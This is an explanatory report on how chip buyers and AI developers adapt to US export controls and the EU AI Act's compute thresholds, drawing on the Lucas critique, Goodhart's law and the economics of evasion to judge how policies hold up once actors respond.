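# Testing AI policies against strategic adaptation by the actors they regulate

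## What does it mean to test an AI policy against strategic adaptation?

Strategic adaptation is a change in behaviour that a regulated person or firm makes to reduce the burden of a rule. Chip buyers, AI developers, businesses that deploy AI systems and people who use them can all adapt in this way. Testing an AI policy against strategic adaptation means asking how these actors would respond to the policy, and whether it would still serve its purpose after they adapted. Officials can test a policy with reasoning, exercises and simulations before they adopt it, and again with data afterwards.

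Much of the discussion concerns US export controls and the European Union's AI Act. Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain countries or users. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first placed such controls on advanced AI chips bound for China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and gave China's military modernisation as a reason. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes full effect by 2027. It covers AI systems and models with a connection to the EU market, and its strictest duties fall on those that pose the most risk (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025).

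Both bodies of law use compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a legal duty or restriction applies. The AI Act sets one for general-purpose models. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts, and a model's training computation is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

For chips, the American rules use total processing performance (TPP). The formula, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, which is exactly where the most tightly controlled category begins. (A chip that packs its performance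 into a small area can enter that category from 1,600.)

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 126 H100e.

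### The fixed-futures problem

Governments already have a method for testing policies against possible futures. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, calls it policy stress-testing, or wind tunnelling. A team takes a set of scenarios, often four, and splits into one group per scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has happened and marks each policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The facilitator then records the marks in a table. Options that work in every scenario can go forward, options that work in none go back for revision, and the rest become contingency plans. The exercise takes about two hours, and the toolkit describes a single workshop as "a rough and ready process".

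The one firm rule for participants is to work within the logic of the scenario and not change it to make the policy work better. This is a sensible guard against officials who favor their own proposal, but taken literally, it also excludes changes that the policy itself would cause.

The scenarios have the same gap. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers departments five futures built from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The futures leave out any intervention by the UK government, again for a good reason, since a future that already contained a policy would be useless for testing it. But this means the firms and users in them have not reacted to the policy being tested, and unless someone taking part in the test works out how they would react, they carry on as before.

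Let the result Y of a policy depend on the policy *p*, the state of the world *s* and people's behaviour *b*. A test with fixed futures computes Y(*p*, *s*, *b*(*s*)), in which behaviour varies between futures but not with the policy. The actual result is Y(*p*, *s*, *b*(*s*, *p*)), in which behaviour also depends on the policy. The difference between the two results is the effect of people's responses to the policy. Leaving out these responses is closely related to the problem described by the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

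*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that runs a strategy through hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. If actors' behaviour in each future doesn't depend on the strategy, adding more futures won't test how they would adapt to it. A modeller can include these responses, but has to do so deliberately.

The same goes for workshops. The British toolkit includes another exercise, the futures wheel, in which a group traces the successive consequences of one change, and suggests using the results in a stress test. Responses to the policy could enter the test that way. However, the emphasis is on *external* events. A 2019 guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) presents wind tunnelling as a way to find those that might force a change of policy.

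Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the broader criticism that risk-based AI regulation treats firms as largely passive recipients of rules. The white paper argues from complex systems theory and reports no data of its own. Its criticism seems too sweeping for the AI Act, which has provisions covering providers established outside the EU. Some commentators see these provisions as an attempt to stop firms from escaping the rules by moving, according to Yew and colleagues, who doubt that the attempt succeeds.

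A small example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a government refuses to license exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to a certain country, and wants to cut the computing capacity that buyers there obtain in a year by at least half. The scenarios are two of the British futures. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and adoption stays limited. In Take-Off, AI systems come to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks while the United States and China race each other. Every figure in the table is invented.

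| Capacity obtained in a year (H100e, invented) | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rule, buyers' behaviour fixed | 50,000 (cut of 75%): robust | 100,000 (cut of 90%): robust |
| Rule, buyers respond | 80,000 (cut of 60%): robust | 600,000 (cut of 40%): modify |

"Fixed" means that buyers go without the restricted chips and buy everything else as they would have without the rule. In the bottom row they look for replacements, and in Slow Burn they find 30,000 H100e in weaker American chips and domestic ones. In Take-Off they find 500,000: 200,000 in weaker chips, 150,000 in domestic chips, and 150,000 that they smuggle in or rent abroad. The rule therefore appears to work best in Take-Off under the fixed test, but worst there under the responsive test. This reversal happens because every way around the rule is worth more where chips are worth more.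 That mechanism is general, but the numbers are invented and prove only that such a reversal is possible.

### What regulated actors can do

A regulated actor has roughly eight courses open to it, and may take several at once.

- *Comply.* Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter can seek case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. An exporter who pays for the tests and reports the results honestly complies.
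- *Comply minimally*, which is to do the least that satisfies the wording of a duty. Imagine a developer who must publish a summary of its training data and publishes one too vague for anybody to use.
- *Avoid*, by lawfully arranging things so that the rule does not apply or costs less. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export controls, and by Epoch AI's count China imported about 220,000 H100e of it before Washington restricted that chip as well.
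- *Evade*, by breaking the rule and hiding it. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China; this is an allegation, not a court's finding.
- *Substitute* another product. Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei's AI chips, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025.
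- *Relocate* the activity. Chinese customers can rent capacity in data centres outside China, which Epoch AI describes as generally permitted under the current rules, subject to restrictions on end use and to sanctions screening.
- *Withdraw a product.* A developer might keep a model out of the EU altogether. It would have to keep the model's outputs out too, because the AI Act also covers systems whose output people use there.
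- *Lobby for change.* A chip designer might ask the government to raise the TPP line. The Bureau of Industry and Security took public comments on its February 2025 correction for about a month.

This list is not complete. Paz, for example, adds that firms may shift risk to downstream users. Not every response defeats the rule, either. If a rule is meant to keep the strongest chips out of a country, it has partly worked when a buyer there settles for a weaker one.

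Officials sometimes forecast how regulated actors will respond to a rule, at least when estimating paperwork. In the 2026 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more licence applications a year because exporters are more likely to apply when refusal is no longer presumed. This is the right kind of reasoning, but it covers only a very small part of how exporters might adapt.

### When evasion pays

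The usual starting point for predicting evasion is an expected-value comparison. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, over and above the best lawful course; *q* the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach; F the penalty; and H the cost of hiding. Evasion pays when

G > *q* × F + H.

In another invented example, a reseller can earn $20 million more by smuggling a shipment of servers than by selling it lawfully. The probability of punishment is 25 percent, the penalty is $60 million, and front companies and false papers cost $3 million. The right-hand side is 0.25 × 60 + 3 = $18 million, so smuggling pays by $2 million. The break-even probability is (20 − 3) / 60, or about 28 percent, so slightly stronger enforcement would make smuggling unprofitable.

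Real values of *q* are hard to find. To estimate how many chips smugglers had moved, Epoch AI needed the share of diverted computing capacity that is detected. It chose a median of 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The invented reseller makes $11 million at 10 percent and loses $31 million at 80 percent, so current knowledge doesn't establish whether it would make or lose money. Epoch AI's figure also counts chips that journalists or investigators notice, and a smuggler exposed by a newspaper has not yet been penalized. However, Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender once can reveal earlier shipments, so one detection may bring penalties for many deals.

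Because G is the gain over the best *lawful* course, a government can change the incentive to evade without changing enforcement. If a new lawful outlet brought the reseller an extra $5 million, G would fall to $15 million and smuggling would lose $3 million. Closing a lawful outlet increases the incentive to smuggle, and Epoch AI counts the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 among the changes that encouraged smuggling.

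Avoidance, by contrast, carries no penalty, so a firm weighs only what it would save against what the rearrangement would cost. For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and maximum fines of €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A firm that saved €400,000 by openly breaking the law and risked a €35 million fine would lose money on average if the probability of the fine exceeded about 1.1 percent. Since €35 million is a maximum, a fine of a tenth of that may be a fairer guess, which would raise the threshold to about 11 percent. In either case, a firm has reason to escape the cost of compliance and equally good reason to stay within the letter of the law, which is why Yew and colleagues expect "avoision", conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion.

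The comparison omits factors that matter a great deal in some cases. A large chip maker caught smuggling could lose customers and the goodwill of licensing officials, which may be worth more to it than any fine. Norms also lead many people and firms to obey rules they would profit from breaking, because they think the rules are legitimate or because their peers obey. And some actors are unable to comply. A three-person start-up with no lawyer may breach a documentation duty and gain nothing by it, and a larger penalty would not give it the legal help it needs to comply.

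### Other reasons a rule can miss

A rule can also miss its target when nobody has tried to get around it, for example because the technology has changed. If better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with half the FLOP, models that used to exceed a compute threshold will fall below it. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests for this kind of failure by freezing a university's published rules, raising the capability of a hypothetical AI system step by step, and recording the first step at which the documents no longer yield a complete response. The test does not include any change in how people respond to the rules.

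Ignorance is another cause. A small firm that sells a recruitment tool in Europe may not know that the AI Act covers it.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Guidance helps a firm that doesn't know the rule, and revising the number can fix an outdated threshold, but a firm that sized its model to stay under the old threshold can do the same with the new one. Telling the causes apart requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the rule, and a few signs help. Adaptation should appear among the actors the rule binds and start around the time they learn of it. At a threshold, it should produce bunching, an excess of cases just on the side with fewer obligations. Technical change also affects unregulated developers, and developers who don't know about a threshold have no reason to stop just short of it.

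These signs do not always settle a case. The Government Office for Science reports that in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a system it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' cost. A firm that cannot freely buy the best chips has an extra reason to use less computation, but every developer has some reason to. How much of the saving was a response to export controls depends on what DeepSeek would have done if it could have bought all the chips it wanted.

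## Why can the effects of an AI policy not be read off behaviour before it?

Projecting earlier behaviour forward is one way to estimate what would have happened without a rule. Officials often use the same projection to forecast what will happen once the rule is in place. That forecast can be wrong even if the projection is a good estimate of what would have happened without the rule, because the people and firms in the old data had no rule to respond to.

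The best-known statement of this problem is the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Lucas conceded that these models forecast the next few quarters well and would probably get better at it, but he argued that this success has no bearing on whether they can compare policies.

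### Lucas's argument

The models he criticised have the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is the state of the economy in period *t*, such as output and prices. The term *x*ₜ covers outside influences, including taxes and whatever else the government controls, and εₜ is a random shock. The parameters θ are numbers that an economist estimates from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist feeds its future values of *x* into F and computes the future values of *y*. This only works if θ stays the same whichever policy the government picks.

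Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions. Households decide how much to spend, and firms how much to invest, partly on the basis of what they expect taxes, prices and incomes to be. A government that changes how it sets taxes changes those expectations, and with them the decisions. So he wrote policy as a rule with its own parameters λ and a random disturbance ηₜ, and let θ depend on λ:

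*x*ₜ = G(*y*ₜ, λ, ηₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ(λ), εₜ).

A new policy is a new λ. It affects the economy through both *x* and θ(λ), but the old method captures only the effect through *x*. An economist who knows how θ varies with λ can still make forecasts. But data from a single policy show θ at only one value of λ, so they can't show how θ would change under another policy.

Lucas's most famous example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The big models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas, who worked with output instead of unemployment, showed how this pattern could appear in the data even if the government could not exploit it.

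Each seller in his example sees the price in her own market but not the general price level. When her price rises by more than she expected, either demand for her product has gone up, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices are rising, which isn't. She can't tell which, so she produces somewhat more. Across all sellers,

output = trend + *a* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *a* is 0.5, inflation has averaged 2 percent, and sellers have come to expect that rate. Output, as a percentage above trend, is then 0.5 × inflation − 1. An economist who finds this line in the data will forecast that 6 percent inflation raises output to 2 percent above trend. But once sellers expect 6 percent, the constant falls from −1 to −3 and output returns to trend. The slope, *a*, can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of price differences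 between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected. If policy makes inflation more erratic, σ² rises and sellers respond less to any given price increase.

The old method can also *underestimate* a policy. Lucas considered a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Forecasters had treated such credits as permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to lapse has a reason to buy now. In his model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

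1 + *r* + (*u* − *v*)(1 − δ),

where *r* is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, *u* is the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and *v* is the chance that an existing one continues. With *r* = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a credit that firms believe is permanent (*u* = 0, *v* = 1) gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and then stays away for five on average (*u* = 0.2, *v* = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas added that the ratio would probably be smaller if the model allowed for slower adjustment. A chip buyer who expects a licensing policy to tighten has a similar reason to hurry, so purchases made when access seemed secure could be a poor guide to purchases made when it doesn't.

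### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

People often cite two other laws alongside the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued at about the same time that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more people corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His examples included school test scores.

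The AI Act's compute threshold shows how these ideas differ. Regulators use training computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability, and therefore its risk. If Lucas's argument applies, a forecast of how many models will cross the threshold goes wrong because developers change their training plans in response to it. That could happen even if computation were a perfect measure of capability and every developer reported it truthfully.

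Under Goodhart's law, training computation would become a weaker proxy for capability once legal duties depend on it. Developers who want a capable model without those duties have a reason to get more out of each FLOP, or to use less computation in training and more when the model is running. Models under the threshold would then be more capable than models trained with the same amount of computation used to be. Under Campbell's law, we would also expect corrupted figures, such as totals that leave out part of a training run, and engineering choices that only make sense as a way to lower the total. A regulator would need counts of models to catch the failed forecast, capability tests below the threshold to catch the weakened proxy, and audits of computing records to catch the false totals.

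### A forecast of how many models the rules will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 released models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of compute by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval), with a median of 165. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above this threshold because it treats them as posing systemic risk.

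Kumar and Manning start with all the computation the world uses for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. This rate is an average of historical growth (6.3-fold) and another analyst's forecast (3.4-fold), with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

Kumar and Manning then divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much computation in total, and the forecast assumes that this pattern continues. It also assumes a share for each year's largest model, which typically takes between 5 and 50 percent of that year's training computation. A program, which they ran 1,000 times, draws models of each size until it has used up the computation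 available for that size, then counts how many exceed the threshold.

Nothing in this procedure depends on the threshold. It assumes that developers in 2028 will spread their computation over models as they did between 2017 and 2023, although the AI Act's duties for the largest models began only in August 2025. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules could make releasing models within their scope less attractive, in which case the forecast would be too high, but they don't estimate the effect. The forecast could also be too low, because their database misses some models and because companies that modify an existing model may also come under the rules.

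They also checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and all the historical counts fell within the 90 percent intervals. This is good evidence that the method tracks the growth of AI while the rules stay the same. It is also the kind of success that Lucas thought irrelevant to comparing policies, because the check covers the same period as the data used for the estimates.

Developers' response to a compute threshold could change how many models exceed it. The median forecast is 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025 and 165 by the end of 2028, an increase of 120. If developers kept 20 percent of those 120 models below the threshold, the count in 2028 would be 165 − 0.2 × 120 = 141.

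However, it is implausible that all developers are equally able to respond. A developer that planned a model of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up over 90 percent of its computation to stay below 10²⁵. The median forecast puts 7 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025 and 81 by the end of 2028, so the number between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ grows from 38 to 84, an increase of 46. If only the developers of these 46 additional models can respond, the effect is much smaller.

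| Share of models able to respond that developers keep below 10²⁵ FLOP (assumed) | Count in 2028 if all new models can respond | Count in 2028 if only those planned below 10²⁶ FLOP can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 165 | 165 |
| 10% | 153 | 160 |
| 20% | 141 | 156 |
| 50% | 105 | 142 |

The shares are invented, and subtracting one median from another is only an approximation. The variation also leaves out what developers do with the computation they save, which they might use to train additional models just below the threshold.

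Even the lowest figure in the table is inside the published interval of 103 to 306, so for an official deciding how many staff a regulator needs, uncertainty about the growth of AI probably matters more than adaptation. The 23 models that disappear in the bottom right cell matter more to someone who cares about risk, because they belong to the developers who were most eager to avoid the duties.

The forecast is more useful as a counterfactual, but it is too imprecise to show by itself whether developers responded to the threshold. A count of 140 models at the end of 2028 could mean that developers had kept a fifth of their new models below the threshold, or that computation had grown more slowly than expected. Evidence that developers avoid the threshold would have to come from the sizes of individual models.

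### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and co-authors, describes a game between someone who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases and someone who wants to be accepted. The second player can change her features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), and does so when acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The rule-maker anticipates this and looks for the rule that will still classify people correctly by their *original* features after they have responded to it. The paper gives an efficient way to get close to the best rule when costs have a certain simple structure, but the problem is computationally hard when costs are arbitrary.

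Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that its developer originally planned at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and developers are willing to cut a training run by up to 20 percent to avoid the duties. If the threshold is 10²⁵, any developer who planned less than 1.25 × 10²⁵ can escape. Lowering the threshold to 8 × 10²⁴ would solve this, since a 20 percent cut from 10²⁵ ends exactly there. But a developer who planned 9 × 10²⁴, whom the regulator never meant to cover, would then cut its run to just under 8 × 10²⁴ and get a slightly worse model, which benefits nobody. The regulator would also need to know the 20 percent figure to choose the new threshold, and data from before the rule don't contain it.

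Juan Perdomo and co-authors, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), consider the more general case in which a prediction changes what it predicts. Let φ stand for the settings of a predictor, D(φ) for the distribution of outcomes once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(*z*; φ) for the loss, or penalty for error, when the outcome is *z*. The settings φ* are *performatively stable* if

φ* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; φ) over φ, when outcomes *z* come from D(φ*).

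At a stable point φ*, refitting the predictor to the behaviour that φ* brings about would not improve it. One way to look for such a point is to refit after every round of responses. Perdomo and co-authors prove that this converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how strongly outcomes respond to a change in φ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.

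Suppose a regulator announces how many models it expects above the threshold and hires inspectors in proportion. To avoid inspections, developers keep 4 models below the threshold for every 10 in the forecast. If 165 models would cross it with no inspectors, the actual number is 165 − 0.4 × forecast. A forecast of 165 therefore produces only 99 models. The regulator then forecasts 99 and gets about 125, forecasts 125 and gets 115, and eventually settles near 118, where the forecast matches the outcome. For a forecast of an average with squared-error loss, γ/β equals 1, so a response of 0.4 is weak enough for refitting to converge. If the response were 1.2, a forecast of 165 would lead developers to keep every model below the threshold, a forecast of zero would lead all 165 to cross it, and refitting would alternate between the two forecasts indefinitely.

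Stability only means that the forecast comes true. If every developer narrowly avoided a threshold, a forecast of zero covered models could be stable even though the rule did nothing for safety.

### Have parameters shifted in practice?

Lucas's argument shows that parameters *can* move when policy does. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) emphasise in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* that how much they move is an empirical question. Past changes in policy may have been too small to matter, or people may keep forming their expectations in the old way.

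For a long time, tests produced evidence against the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique, and their own test on British money demand also gave evidence against it. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a meta-analysis, attributed the apparent support to badly specified models and their handling of expectations.

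Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare two kinds of model. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas attacked, predict inflation and output from their past values. Forward-looking models derive their equations from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead, and economists developed them largely to escape his critique. The Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures in October 1979, so a model vulnerable to the critique should have different parameters before and after that date.

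The backward-looking model showed no significant change (p = 0.35). Both versions of the forward-looking model changed significantly, with p-values of 0.0015 and about 10⁻¹⁴, although in the simpler version the whole shift was in the equations' constants. A reader of Lucas would expect nearly the opposite. When the test searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model also showed some instability (p = 0.019), though far less than the forward-looking versions.

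But these tests can miss a real shift. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique matters by construction. The standard test, the superexogeneity test, could not detect it in small samples. Ericsson and Irons had relied on tests of this type.

One reason, which Lubik and Surico (2006) identified in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, is that a change in policy can alter both the parameters of an equation and the size of its random errors, while common stability tests assume that the errors stay the same size. They simulated an economy 20,000 times with a policy change like the Federal Reserve's. A standard test, calibrated to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, detected the change in the inflation equation in only 9 percent of cases, while a corrected test detected it in 45 percent. For output, the standard test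 detected the change in 3 percent of cases and the corrected test in 17 percent, so even the corrected test usually missed it.

The standard test again found no shift in the inflation or output equations when applied to American data from 1960 to 2005. With the correction, Lubik and Surico found shifts in both equations, which they dated to 1981 and 1983, and a shift in the Federal Reserve's behaviour in 1980.

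This considerably weakens the earlier negative findings, though it doesn't prove Lucas right about the size of the effect. The effect was built into the simulated economies. The timing in the real data fits a response to monetary policy, but other things also changed in the early 1980s, and economists still disagree about how much of the calmer period that followed came from good policy and how much from luck. Lubik and Surico acknowledge that their results depend on their model.

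All of these tests concern inflation, output and money, and none involves AI developers or chip buyers. There is reason to expect developers and buyers to respond more strongly. Most households never notice a change in the Federal Reserve's operating procedures, but an AI company whose next model is close to a legal threshold will have lawyers who know exactly where the threshold is. The response will be harder to detect, however. Economists still disagree after four decades of quarterly data, so this kind of test is unlikely to settle much with a few years of data on AI rules.

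### Can a better model avoid the problem?

Lucas's followers tried to build models on "deep" parameters, such as how patient households are or how firms turn labour and machines into goods. Policy shouldn't change these, so a model that derives people's decisions from them should still hold under a new policy. The instability that Estrella and Fuhrer found is a problem for this approach. Samuel Hurtado notes in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, a Bank of Spain working paper, that the parameters of these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models also shift after policy changes when the models are misspecified. If a model leaves out something that people care about, its estimate of their patience may partly reflect the missing factor and change when that factor does.

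Simulated AI companies can adapt only in ways that the model's designer allowed for. The designer might, for example, treat the cost of complying with an audit duty as fixed, when the real cost could fall once consultants start selling ready-made paperwork.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, measure how the economy responded to surprise departures from the existing policy rule, including departures that people learned of before they took effect. They show that, for a broad family of linearised models, these responses are enough to work out what would happen under a different rule, and that the answer is robust to the Lucas critique if their assumptions hold. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, point out that the method requires only the effects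 of each shock over time, not the rest of the model that generated them.

This method is difficult to apply to AI policy. There have been few surprises to learn from, and the method relies on a linearised model, in which twice the change produces twice the response. Responses to compute thresholds may not be proportional in this way, because a developer may ignore a threshold completely until its next training run is about to cross it.

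### When earlier data still help

Old data are most reliable when the policy change is small. Lubik and Surico borrow the word "modest" for changes that do not visibly alter private behaviour. If the Bureau of Industry and Security added one question to its licence form, last year's applications would be a good guide to next year's. A change to a threshold, though, can be small for one firm and large for another. Raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes no difference to most developers, but it can change what a developer does if its next model needs 1.05 × 10²⁵.

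Data from before a policy are also more useful when substitutes take a long time to arrive. Nobody can build an advanced chip factory in a few months, so import records from before an export control help show how much capacity a country will lack in the first year. Smuggling and renting can respond faster. Lucas warned against relying on slow adjustment. Some policies change behaviour immediately, and slow changes still matter when they come. In his example, Phillips curves estimated from older data roughly predicted the start of the inflation under way as he wrote, but not the shift in the curve that the inflation then caused.

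Some parameters also depend much less on a given rule than others. The 3.4-fold growth rate that Kumar and Manning took from another forecast combines more chips (1.35-fold a year), more efficient chips (1.65-fold) and a larger share of capacity in use for AI (1.5-fold). A European threshold for models is unlikely to affect chip efficiency but could easily affect the size of the models developers build. A forecaster can therefore hold chip efficiency fixed and vary model size. For an export control, it would not be safe to hold any of the three growth factors fixed in the target country.

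The most useful data come from similar rules in the past. Lucas thought that responses become predictable when the government follows a settled rule that people understand, because the data then show how behaviour varies with the rule. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Chip controls are beginning to offer such data. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under an earlier set of limits, which is a good reason to expect another chip designed to fit under the next set.

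The AI Act has no close precedent. Lucas faced the same problem with the American investment tax credit of 1962, and thought its novelty might make it impossible to work out what firms had expected when it was introduced. A forecaster can borrow estimates from other laws with thresholds, such as tax laws. But a company that crosses a tax threshold usually loses only money, while an AI developer that stays below a compute threshold may have to give up some of its model's capabilities.

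## What did chip sellers and buyers do when export controls bound them?

The United States has revised its controls on AI chips for China several times since October 2022, and sellers and buyers have adapted as the rules changed. The table lists the main rounds, and its last column shows how long the US government took to change the relevant rule.

| Rule | What it turned on | Main response | Time to change |
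| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Arithmetic performance combined with interconnect speed | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, with slower interconnects | 12 months |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | Nvidia sold the H20, weak in arithmetic and strong in memory | 18 months |
| October 2023 | The chip's destination and the buyer's headquarters | Chinese firms rented chips in third countries | 37 months |
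| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20 | Smugglers met part of the demand | 3 months (lifted) |
| December 2025 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Sellers applied to ship 3.4 million chips and delivered few | Still in force in late November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Computing capacity that data centres provide to Chinese-headquartered firms | Too early to tell | |

### Chips built to fit the limits

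The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high arithmetic performance with a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. Because the rule covered only chips with both features, a seller could avoid it by reducing whichever one mattered less to buyers. Nvidia kept the arithmetic performance of its A100 and H100 roughly the same, slowed the interconnect, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

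ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year, or 155,000 H100e together. In the two years before the controls, they had bought about 62,000 H100e of A100s. Demand for AI chips took off after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the rule didn't necessarily cause the increase, and China might have bought far more without it. But for a year the rule left Chinese buyers a large legal supply of chips nearly as good as the ones it restricted.

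In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the thresholds. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, it replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. Sellers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the interconnect. Splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, didn't help either, because small chips with the same density could still be covered. BIS also required sellers to notify it before exporting chips in a "gray zone" below the main thresholds.

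Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the H200. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the H20's is roughly 2,400, half the main limit of 4,800. But Nvidia gave the H20 very high memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, which the thresholds didn't measure. Bandwidth matters a great deal for inference, the running of a finished model, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that purpose.

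Buyers adapted too, by purchasing more chips. The October 2023 thresholds limited the performance of each chip but not how many a customer could buy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, six times the number of A800s and H800s combined, though over a somewhat longer period. Those H20s amount to roughly 220,000 H100e, but this figure understates their value for inference because H100e measures only arithmetic performance.

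BIS knew that buyers adapt. When a commenter asked for more time before rules like the October 2022 one took effect, the agency replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS nonetheless took a year to restrict the first pair of redesigned chips and a year and a half to restrict the H20.

The terms the Bureau of Industry and Security set for H200 sales in January 2026 would have blocked all three of these chips. They limit TPP to 21,000 and memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. They also apply only to chips already on sale in the United States, and exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

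### One lawful outlet closes and another opens

Closing a lawful outlet for chips can lead to smuggling. After the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, resellers moved more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips into China between April and July, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites.

It is hard to say how much of this the requirement caused. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing capacity tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. Much of the increase in capacity therefore came from better chips. Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, reached the market in quantity in 2025, and smugglers would have wanted it whatever the US government did about the H20.

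The reversal in July is more informative. When Washington lifted the restriction, demand on the grey market seemed to fall, as the expected-value comparison predicts when buying legally becomes more attractive. But China then restricted imports of the H20, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

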